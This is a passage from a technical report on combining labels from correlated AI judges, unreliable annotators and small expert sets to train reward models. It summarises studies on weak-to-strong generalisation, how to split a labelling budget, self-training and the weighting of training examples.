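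AI judges are not exact copies, but they share training data and methods and often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

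effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation where their errors were independent. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and on a second dataset the best single judge scored 84.2% while the panel scored 77.7%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the first dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using Dawid and Skene's method instead of majority vote lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the first dataset but raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on a third. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

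More accurate judges can be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, while a panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding weaker judges can therefore make a panel more diverse without making its vote more accurate.

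A statistical model can account for some dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for every pair of judges to the weighted vote. If two judges tend to accept the same bad answers, the term for that pair can be negative, which discounts their agreement. The paper fits the model to the votes of six AI judges without using true labels.

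| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Weighted vote with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that combining judges' votes as if they were independent can give the wrong answer on a fixed share of cases, however many judges a developer adds and even if every judge is better than chance. Their model avoids this failure only if it correctly describes how the judges' votes depend on one another. If all the judges favour long answers, a developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the judges agree because an answer is good or because it is long.

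### What a few expert labels add

Even ten expert labels can show whether a source is usually right or usually wrong. A source with accuracy 0.8 has a 97% chance of matching the expert on at least six of ten random cases, while a source with accuracy 0.2 has less than a 1% chance.

With a larger expert set, the developer can test whether A and B err independently. If they do, both should be wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, or about 12 of 200. If both are wrong on 30, their errors are clearly correlated, and the developer should not count their votes as independent evidence.

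Expert labels can also reveal mistakes that every source makes, but only if experts judge some of the cases where the sources agree. In a random sample of 200 pairs from Kohli's first dataset, all nine judges would agree on about 64 pairs and be wrong on about six of those.

Knowing that judges share errors does not necessarily improve their combined vote. Kohli weighted the judges by their accuracy against the human labels, which raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels to choose between a majority vote, a stricter majority and two rules designed for correlated errors. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure selected the plain majority every time. In a strict test on preference pairs, choosing a rule this way improved precision by only 0.12 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

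The labels are more useful for deciding whether to use the panel at all, since a single judge may do better. A developer who only wants to know the share of good answers can also subtract the panel's average error, as with a single judge. However, the judges' shared mistakes make the panel less useful for reducing variance.

### Preferences from annotators of unknown reliability

Reward models often learn from many annotators who each compare different pairs of outputs. Two annotators who never judge the same pair have no agreement score, so their reliability has to be estimated in another way. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, connect them through a shared reward model. They add a trust value, α, for each annotator to the usual formula for a preference:

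P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's. An annotator with trust α = 1 prefers A with probability 0.88, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 prefers A with probability 0.12. Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together. An annotator's trust tends to rise if their choices match the current rewards, move towards zero if the choices are unrelated to the rewards, and become negative if the choices consistently oppose them, in which case a choice of A counts as evidence for B.

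The sign ambiguity also arises here, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with equal trust in all annotators and all rewards at zero, so that the first updates follow the majority. They simulated four annotators and counted how often the method learned rewards in the right direction over 200 runs.

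| Annotators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

In another test with every possible mix of ten annotators, the method got the direction right in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones.

Hosseini and colleagues then used the method to train simulated robots, with three reliable annotators and one with reversed preferences. On a task of sweeping an object into a target, the policy succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. The success rate of PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all annotators as equally reliable, stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half the new method's success rate. The differences were smaller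 when the fourth annotator chose at random.

A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. The researchers trained a simulated walking robot on 500 comparisons from two reliable annotators, two random ones and a fifth who was either reversed or random. The final reward was 533 when the fifth annotator was reversed and 263 when the fifth was random. With more comparisons, the method reached a reward of about 950 using the group with the reversed annotator. A version that used Dawid and Skene's error rates instead of trust values levelled off at about 850 and became unstable late in training.

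These simulated annotators were unusually consistent. A real annotator might reverse every choice after misreading the instructions, but most errors are less regular. When a simulated annotator reversed only some choices at random, trust settled near zero or slightly above it, and the method mostly ignored that annotator. The method also needs most annotators to be reliable, though a developer could instead use a few expert comparisons to set the direction of the rewards. Hosseini and colleagues leave such external checks to future work.

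A single trust value also cannot describe an annotator who judges some kinds of cases well and others badly. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) simulated four annotators with different areas of expertise. On a walking task, a policy earned a reward of 259 when trained with a randomly chosen annotator for each comparison, and 890 when trained with the best-qualified one. The researchers gave the algorithm each annotator's areas of expertise. A developer would have to estimate them, and the researchers' preliminary attempts suggested that estimating them is difficult.

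## Training on weak labels first and expert labels second

The simplest way to combine two kinds of labels is to use them one after the other. In *sequential fine-tuning*, a developer trains a model on many cheap labels and then continues training it on the expert set. The developer doesn't need to know the labels' error rates, and no case needs both kinds of label. Training in this order gave the best result in the earlier test on clothing images.

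Weak labels can teach a model the general task, and expert labels can then adjust its standards. Suppose a developer wants a model that judges medical answers. The model can first train on 10,000 verdicts by an AI judge and learn, for instance, that wrong doses and vague advice usually make an answer bad. Physicians may be stricter than the AI judge about missing warnings. If the model can already recognise a missing warning, a few hundred labels from physicians may be enough to teach it how much that omission matters. Learning the whole task from physicians' labels alone would probably take many more.

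Researchers in this area often use a small AI model to produce the cheap labels and call them *weak labels*.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied training on weak labels alone. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As an analogy, they let a small model supervise a large one:

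1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new cases.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on these weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student − small model) / (ceiling − small model)

If the small model is right on 70% of cases, the student on 80% and the ceiling model on 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied every weak label, including the wrong ones, would recover none of it.

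The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning on weak labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
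| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models were similar in size |
| Preference data for ChatGPT's reward models | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can surpass its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. The student can easily learn a simple systematic mistake in the labels, such as rejecting every decimal, but scattered mistakes are hard to imitate. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did.

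The researchers also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. On the language datasets, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Training models of intermediate size in turn, each on labels from the one before, improved results on chess but not in reward modelling, the task closest to the subject of this report.

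Mallen and Belrose later found that the confidence term did not improve sequential fine-tuning. This agrees with the original paper's results for smaller models and with a 2024 follow-up by Scherlis and colleagues, so the large gain may require a very large student model.

Other researchers have examined which weak labels help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and whether the two models know different things. More weak labels are not always better, even when they are free. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) compared training a strong model on all of a weak model's solutions with training it on a selected part of them. With solutions from Llama2-7b, the strong model's accuracy was 42.4% using all of them and 53.7% using the selection. Selection also raised accuracy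 with two other weak models, by about 5 and 14 percentage points.

### Three budget regimes

Mallen and Belrose tested whether a developer should spend part of the budget on better labels, which Burns and colleagues had not asked. They used yes-or-no versions of similar language tasks. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels, and the student was Llama-3 8B. The datasets' own correct labels stood in for expert labels. An expert label cost 1 unit and a weak label cost 0.10. The student trained on weak labels, then on expert labels for different cases. Each stage ended when performance on a validation set stopped improving, and the labels in that set also counted towards the budget.

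Averaged over five tasks, the best use of the money changed with the size of the budget:

- **Up to 64 units, weak labels only.** This budget buys 64 expert labels or 640 weak ones. Even 640 weak labels are too few for the student to learn all it can from them, so more of them are still the best purchase.
- **From 256 to under 1,024 units, a mixture.** The developer can afford enough weak labels for their benefit to level off, but not enough expert labels to train on those alone. Once the benefit of weak labels levels off, the rest of the money does more good when spent on experts.
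- **From 1,024 units, expert labels only.** There are now enough expert labels to teach the task without help.

Mallen and Belrose also tabulated the best mixture for several budgets, averaged over three tasks. Their table gives weak labels as a fraction of all labels. The last column below converts that fraction into a share of the budget, assuming the developer spends all of it.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money |
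|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 0.9 | about 47% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 0.3 | about 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0 | 0% |

With 257 units, a weak share of 0.9 means about 1,220 weak labels and 135 expert ones, so about half of the money goes to experts. Because the table rounds the shares, that portion could be anywhere from 36% to 66%. At 1,025 units, a weak share of 0.3 means spending only about 42 units on weak labels, which is close to the rule that such budgets should buy only expert labels.

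Under the square-root rule for estimating an average, the best ratio of weak to expert labels is the same at every budget. But in these experiments the best ratio falls as the budget grows, because the model learns less from each additional weak label.

The boundaries between the regimes are approximate. Accuracies varied by 1 to 3 points across three runs, and each entry is the best of several mixtures tried, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance. Using a larger labelling model narrowed the range of budgets for which mixing was useful, because its weak labels were more effective on their own. Changing the price of a weak label had little effect on the overall pattern.

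The price of 0.10 leaves out the cost of training the labelling model. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 correct labels, which would have cost 8,000 units at the expert price, almost twice the largest budget in the table. This does not matter if the labelling model only simulates a cheap source that already exists, such as crowd workers. But a developer who had to train the labelling model would first need thousands of expert labels, and could train the student on those instead.

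Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at 65 units, and by 1 or 2 points at the two largest budgets. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the training labels but hardly at all on the quality of the labels in the prompt. Requesting expert labels for the cases where the model was least certain also helped at the low end of the mixed regime. All these training methods kept the two stages separate, so the experiments do not show whether sequential fine-tuning is better than the corrections described in earlier sections.

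### Larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU with larger students. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, supplied weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 expert labels reliably brought out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten expert labels, the smallest number OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. For that model, Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying.

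This fits the explanation of why weak labels work. If the student already has the knowledge, the weak stage mostly shows it which task to perform. A larger student needs fewer examples for that, so a small number of expert labels can show it the task without adding errors. The mixed regime then begins and ends at smaller budgets.

Mallen and Belrose call their evidence for this weak. GPT-4o mini may have done well because its earlier training had already made it good at such questions, or because of details of the fine-tuning service. The tasks were also common in pretraining data. Even a large model might need many more labels for a task it cannot already do. The boundaries of 64, 256 and 1,024 units therefore apply to one student and a few tasks, and would probably differ for a current model.

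Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) later tested a related approach in *Balancing the Budget*, dividing money between written example answers and preference pairs. Training on example answers alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 annotated examples, while a combination worked best with larger budgets, often with a growing share for preference pairs. Training on example answers first, even with less than 10% of the budget, improved results by 15–20% on tests such as school mathematics problems. This resembles the pattern in Mallen and Belrose's results, since an inexpensive first stage prepares the model for a second one. But the two kinds of data differ in form as well as in price, and neither is a less accurate version of the other, so the study does not replicate the three regimes. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) addresses how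 to carry a division of the budget over from small models to large ones.

### When cheap labels reduce the need for expert labels

The budget experiments show that a weak stage can help, but not which properties of the weak labels make it help. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, by Yuchen Zhu and colleagues, gives conditions under which a weak stage provably reduces the number of expert labels needed. In their example, an experienced doctor gives a few preferences and student doctors give many. Training on unlimited preferences from the experienced doctor would produce the *expert policy*, and training on unlimited preferences from the students would produce the *proxy policy*. A policy's *response distribution* for a request gives the probability of each possible response.

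The 2024 preprint has four conditions:

1. **Shared level sets.** If the expert policy has the same response distribution for two requests, so does the proxy policy, and the reverse. The doctor and the students must sort patients into the same groups, although they may treat a group differently.
2. **Image inclusion.** Every response distribution of the expert policy also occurs in the proxy policy for some request. The students must be able to give all the advice the doctor gives, even if they give it to the wrong patients.
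3. **Finite-dimensional encoding.** A fixed list of numbers is enough to describe any of these response distributions, and similar lists correspond to similar distributions.
4. **Lipschitz continuity.** If the proxy policy treats two requests almost alike, the expert policy cannot treat them very differently. The difference in the expert policy is at most a fixed multiple of the difference in the proxy policy.

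The following cases illustrate each condition separately.

| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared level sets | Doctor and students both separate headaches on waking from other headaches, but the students give the wrong treatment for them. | Crowd workers recommend painkillers for every headache, while the doctor orders a test for headaches on waking. |
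| Image inclusion | The students order blood tests for the wrong patients. | The students never order a blood test, and the doctor sometimes does. |
| Finite-dimensional encoding | Every answer is a standard letter with two blanks, for the dose and the number of days until the next visit. | Answers are essays of unlimited length, and no fixed list of numbers determines their content. |
| Lipschitz continuity | The doctor's dose is always 1.5 times the students' dose. | The students raise the dose gradually with age, while the doctor switches to a different drug at 65. |

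Slides from the paper's ICML 2025 presentation replace the first and fourth conditions with a single limit on how differently the expert policy can treat two requests. This version is less strict because the students can make distinctions that the doctor ignores, although they must still make every distinction the doctor makes.

If the conditions hold, the proxy policy can be split into an encoder, which turns a request into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list into a response. The expert policy can use the same encoder and decoder with an *adapter* between them that changes the numbers. If the doctor's dose is always 1.5 times the students', the adapter only has to learn to multiply by 1.5. A few expert labels may be enough for this, though they would not be enough to teach a model to read a patient's message and write a reply.

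The method has two stages. The weak stage uses direct preference optimisation to train the encoder and decoder on the students' preference pairs. The expert stage keeps both fixed and trains only the adapter, using the doctor's preference pairs.

The number of expert labels that suffices for the adapter depends on D, the number of dimensions of the short list. The formula contains the factor

(c × √D / ε)^D

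where ε is the error the developer will tolerate and c is a constant that depends on the policies. Without a weak stage, a similar formula applies, but with a much larger number of dimensions, D′, because the model must learn from a general-purpose description of each request. Suppose for simplicity that the quantity in brackets is 10 in both cases. With D = 2 the factor is 100, and with D′ = 8 it is 100 million.

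Both formulas give a number of labels that is certainly enough, so these figures don't predict how many a developer would need. Training on expert labels alone may succeed with far fewer than its formula gives. The proof also assumes that the weak stage has found the encoder and decoder exactly.

The preprint contains no experiments. The ICML slides give a simulated case with three possible responses, in which the proxy policy's probabilities are closer together than the expert policy's. If the expert policy's probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, the proxy policy's are about 49%, 31% and 20%. The case meets the conditions, but this kind of error is easy to correct because both policies rank the responses in the same order.

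Training on weak labels first can also help when a condition fails. In the worked example, a model that learned to reproduce the grader's verdicts would violate image inclusion, because its probability of accepting an answer would never exceed 90%. The developer can fix this by rescaling the model's probabilities.

### Testing the conditions

The conditions concern every possible request, so a developer can't confirm them from a sample but can look for violations. To test for shared level sets, the developer could collect requests to which the proxy policy responds in nearly the same way and ask experts to judge a response to each. If experts want a blood test for three out of ten such patients and rest for the other seven, the weak labels may not capture an important distinction. The split could also come from disagreement among the experts, so some patients need labels from two experts.

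To test image inclusion, the developer could ask experts to write some answers and check whether the proxy policy ever produces similar ones. The other two conditions are harder to test. Lipschitz continuity holds on any finite set of requests if the permitted multiple is large enough, unless the proxy policy treats two of them exactly alike and the expert policy does not. D is also unknown, so the developer would have to try several values.

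Zhu and colleagues propose the conditions mainly as a guide to collecting data. Student doctors have learned which details of a patient's message matter, so they may sort patients much as an experienced doctor would. The researchers would not expect this of crowd workers without medical training. A developer could therefore pay somewhat more for raters who notice the same differences as the experts, even if those raters often choose the wrong response.

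A more direct test is to train one model with the weak stage and one without it, then compare them on expert labels that neither was trained on. This requires no theory, but it leaves fewer expert labels for training. If the developer sets aside 50 of the 200, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points, so the test would detect only a large benefit or a large harm.

### Errors that survive the expert stage

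If the expert stage trains only an adapter, it cannot separate cases that the weak stage represents identically. In an earlier example, an answer had an 80% chance of being good, but the grader accepted it with probability only 0.40 because it often rejects answers of that kind. An ordinary answer with the same acceptance probability has only a (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 29% chance of being good. If the weak stage passes on only each answer's acceptance probability, the adapter receives 0.40 for both answers and has to treat them alike. If the two kinds are equally common, its best estimate for both is a 54% chance of being good, however many expert labels it is trained on.

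Mallen and Belrose's sequential fine-tuning avoids this limit because the expert stage also changes how the model processes a case. This stage can restore a distinction that the model learned in pretraining and ignored during the weak stage. But the expert set has to contain examples of the error. If an error affects 1% of cases, a random set of 200 contains two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Two expert labels may not be enough to overturn what the model learned from thousands of weak ones.

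A shorter weak stage can leave fewer errors for the expert labels to correct. Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the weak labels. They expect that a student trained on unlimited weak labels would eventually imitate the supervisor perfectly. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point according to the correct labels raised the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the weak labels to choose when to stop. In reward modelling, the improvement over training to the end was about 5 points.

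Burns and colleagues regarded this as cheating because they were asking what a developer could achieve without any correct labels. A developer who has expert labels can legitimately use some of them to decide when to end the weak stage. The benefit would probably be smaller than in their experiments, because a few dozen expert labels give a less accurate estimate of the best stopping point than a full test set does.

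## Pseudo-labels, filtering and example weights

Sequential fine-tuning uses every weak label, including the wrong ones, and relies on the expert stage to correct the errors the model learns from them. A developer can instead use the expert set to decide which weakly labelled examples to train on and how much weight to give each one.

### Self-training

In self-training, a reward model that has learned from the expert set labels new cases itself. These labels are *pseudo-labels*, which a model assigns and which then serve as training data. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) gives the procedure for preference pairs:

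1. Train a reward model on the expert-labelled pairs.
2. Use it to predict the better response in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs on which its confidence reaches a threshold.
4. Train the model again on the expert-labelled pairs and the kept pairs, then return to step 2.

A model can learn from its own predictions if features it already recognises occur together with others it does not. Suppose a reward model has learned from 200 expert labels on medical answers that an impossible dose makes an answer bad. It finds 300 impossible doses among 10,000 unlabelled answers and labels those answers bad. Many of the 300 also fail to mention who should avoid the drug. After retraining, the model gives a lower score to any answer with this omission, even if the dose is plausible. Physicians would probably agree with the lower score, although the model did not learn to penalise the omission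 from their labels.

Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose half of all answers that cite a study are good, but the expert set contains ten such answers and by chance eight of them are good. The chance of getting eight or more is 5%, so an expert set with many small groups of answers will probably contain a few misleading groups. The model learns that an answer citing a study has an 80% chance of being good. With a threshold of 0.80, it labels all 500 such answers in the unlabelled data as good, and 250 of these labels are wrong.

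| Answers that cite a study | Labels | Labelled good | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert set | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Training data after one round | 510 | 508 | 99.6% |
| Truth | – | – | 50% |

A model that fits these labels gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1. The procedure chooses pseudo-labels again in every round, but this group would now pass even a threshold of 0.99. Recording each pseudo-label as 0.80 instead of 1 would stop the confidence from growing but would not correct the mistake. For estimating an average, cross-prediction-powered inference avoids the problem by measuring the bias on expert labels left out of training and subtracting it.

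*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a second filter. It trained three reward models on the same comparisons of simulated robot movements, and kept a pseudo-label only if the models' average confidence was high and their predictions were close together. It reports that 100 labelled comparisons gave results comparable to those of a baseline that used 2,000. Disagreement between models can reveal where the expert set gives little guidance. It would probably not reveal the mistake about cited studies, because all three models would have learned from the same ten answers.

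Liu, Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the reward model's expected loss. One term in this limit is the share of wrong pseudo-labels multiplied by the largest possible loss on a comparison. If 10% are wrong and the largest loss is 3, this term is 0.3 however many pseudo-labels the developer adds. A stricter filter lowers the share of wrong labels but leaves fewer cases. Those cases also tend to resemble the expert set more closely, so the model learns less from them.

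### Weighting examples by their effect on the expert set

A filter either keeps an example or discards it. A developer can also multiply each cheap example's loss by a weight, and choose the weights so that training lowers the loss on the expert set. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the training loss is

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + …

Let g₁ be the gradient of ℓ₁, g₂ the gradient of ℓ₂, and G the gradient of the average loss on the expert set. A training step of size h changes the model's parameters by −h(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …). For a small step, the change in the expert-set loss is approximately the inner product of G with this change, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

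change in expert-set loss ≈ −h × (w₁ g₁·G + w₂ g₂·G + …)

Raising w₁ therefore lowers the expert-set loss if g₁·G is positive and raises it if negative. A positive inner product means that a step on the cheap example also lowers the expert-set loss.

Suppose a reward model has two parameters, one that multiplies an answer's accuracy and one that multiplies its length. Both start at zero. For a preference pair, the gradient at this point is −½ times the difference in accuracy and length between the chosen and the rejected answer. The expert set contains one pair, and an AI judge has labelled two others.

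| Pair | Accuracy and length of chosen answer minus rejected | Gradient | Inner product with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | +2, −1 | (−1, 0.5) | – |
| Cheap, first | +2, +1 | (−1, −0.5) | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Cheap, second | −1, +3 | (0.5, −1.5) | −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25 |

The loss on the expert pair starts at 0.693. With h = 0.1, a step on the first cheap pair lowers it to 0.621, and a step on the second raises it to 0.826. If both weights start at 1 and the developer adds 0.4 times the inner product to each, the weights become 1.3 and 0.5. A second change of the same size would bring the second weight to zero, the lowest value allowed.

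Ren and colleagues used this calculation in 2018 to set weights by looking one training step ahead. In 2019, Shu and colleagues' Meta-Weight-Net learned a function that assigns the weights. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues instead calculate how the weights affect the expert-set loss over longer stretches, typically 5–10% of a training run. They adjust the weights after each stretch and repeat the whole run several times. They got much worse results when they looked only one step ahead, which they think may partly explain earlier failures of example weighting.

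They tested the method on reward models, using 155,577 comparisons made by users of Arena, a platform where people compare AI responses. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the same pairs and agreed with the users 68% of the time. In one test, they trained on 45,000 human labels and 110,000 AI labels for other pairs, weighting the examples to lower the loss on 3,000 target comparisons. This target set is called Expert because its requests are sophisticated, but its labels also come from Arena users.

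When every label counted equally, the 45,000 human labels alone gave the lowest loss on 547 held-out comparisons, the AI labels alone gave the highest, and a mixture of the two came in between. With learned weights, the AI labels alone did almost as well as the human labels, and the mixture did best of all.

A second target set, on science, mathematics and programming, is closer to a true expert set. Its labels come from annotators with relevant degrees or work experience and from known answers to mathematics problems. With all the Arena comparisons as training data, learned weights reduced the loss on these subjects from 0.663 to 0.557. Giving every response a 50% chance would give a loss of 0.693. The geometric mean of the probability that the reward model gave to the preferred response rose from about 52% to 57%, which is a clear improvement but still close to 50%.

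Driss and colleagues also tested whether to use these better labels for setting weights or for training directly. At every budget, the best split was to reserve 250 pairs for setting weights and train on the rest. The smallest budget was about 1,700 pairs, so the result may not hold for an expert set of 200.

Discarding most of the cheap data worked badly. TracIn, one of the methods compared, scores each example by inner products like those above and keeps the highest-scoring examples. Keeping 90% of the data gave a loss of 0.643, but keeping 10% gave 1.739, far worse than guessing. People had preferred the shorter response in 81% of the pairs in that 10%, compared with 40% in the full data. The reward model may have learned to score responses by length, although Driss and colleagues did not establish that this caused the high loss.

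Learning weights takes a lot of compute because each adjustment requires more training. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion, so a developer can learn the weights on a small model and use them to train a larger one. A function trained to calculate a weight from the text of a comparison also lets a developer weight new data without repeating the learning process.

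Driss and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model, using a few target cases to choose the right subset of the data can remove a labelling bias that sequential fine-tuning on those cases cannot. In the proof, half of the cheap labels are correct, and the correctly labelled cases cover everything the model has to learn. Weighting can't correct for a grader that rejects every good answer of some kind, such as every correct answer written as a decimal, because the model then has no correct labels for those answers. Lowering the weight of the rejections only limits the damage. Loss correction can handle such errors if the developer knows the error rates for that kind of answer.

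### Curation by people and AI models

In the largest of these projects, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train reward models. People labelled some of the pairs in a first stage that covered about one million. They followed a written protocol, checked facts with a search engine and could ask an AI model to run code, but made the final decision themselves. AI models labelled the other pairs in this stage. The process ran for eight rounds, each with three steps:

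1. Train a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
2. For each human-labelled pair, find similar pairs that nobody has checked. Take eight if the reward model chose the wrong response, and fewer the more confidently it chose the right one.
3. Have several AI models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their votes.

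The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. Each public pair already had a label, which was kept if it matched the choice of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, the AI models chose the label. Another filter used a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. It kept a pair if the original label matched this model's choice and that of either the AI models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling.

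Unlike plain self-training, these filters compare a model's prediction with a label from another source, so a random error in that label is likely to cause a disagreement. Errors shared by the prediction and the label still pass the filter.

The best model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks with 8 billion parameters, while the best earlier open model in the comparison averaged 73.8 with 70 billion. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then added discarded pairs with their labels reversed, which raised the average to 88.6. Reversing labels should help only if most of them were wrong, so the filters seem to have identified bad labels fairly well.

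Tests on an early version with 16 million pairs suggest that label quality mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. In tests of the first round, filtering by AI models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

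How the people worked also made a large difference:

| Human labelling | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| People saw only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| People also saw AI-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
| People used the full protocol and tools | 74.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs, and models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling could be due to chance. Paid human labels were not necessarily good, and most of the benefit came from the notes, rules and tools.

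### Predicting missing human critiques

Some reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that these models often choose correctly for bad reasons, since a choice between two options can be right by chance. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 26% came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of one smaller model's. Training that rewards a model only for choosing correctly also rewards these flawed critiques.

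The reward therefore includes a bonus for critiques that make the same main points as a human critique. A wrong choice earns 0, a correct choice earns 1, and a correct choice with a matching critique earns 1 + λ, where λ is the size of the bonus. Only one of the datasets had human critiques, so a second model, MetaRM, learns from those examples to predict the bonus for the rest.

As training changes the critiques, MetaRM's predictions become outdated. Wang and colleagues updated MetaRM at every step on new critiques of the human-labelled cases, and its accuracy stayed high, while a fixed version became less accurate. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus. The researchers attribute this to equally good critiques earning different rewards depending on the dataset.

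The bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, which does not match the seven results in its table. The bonus is itself a noisy signal, because an AI model, GPT-5 mini, decides whether two critiques match. This method was right on 42 of 49 hand-labelled critiques.

### Better selection with lower benchmark accuracy

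Labels that improve a model on one task can make it a worse judge on others. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score text about images. They trained only a small scoring layer on top of a fixed vision-language model. At first, each training pair consisted of a real caption and an altered copy, in which a red fence might become a blue one.

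The researchers then had a policy write several responses to each request and used automatic checks to mark them right or wrong. They trained a new scoring layer on 3,462 pairs of right and wrong responses. When this layer chose the best of 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the policy's default captions. The layers trained on altered captions had brought no such improvement.

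On VL-RewardBench, which tests how well reward models judge responses about images, the new layer was right on 61.5% of pairs, while two layers trained on altered captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. Li and colleagues explain that the benchmark contains other models' responses, whose errors resemble those in the altered captions, while the new layer had learned to separate one policy's successes from its failures. About 70% of the new layer's training pairs also came from question answering, so they covered other parts of the benchmark poorly.

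The loss did not occur with a 4-billion-parameter model. A layer trained on altered captions scored 68.0%, and further training on checked responses raised this slightly to 69.0%. A new layer trained only on the checked responses scored 61.6%. The gain in captioning also needs some caution, because the same automatic check supplied the training labels and measured the result. The check counts objects from a fixed list that the caption mentions but the image does not contain, so a caption can pass it while being vague or wrong in other ways.

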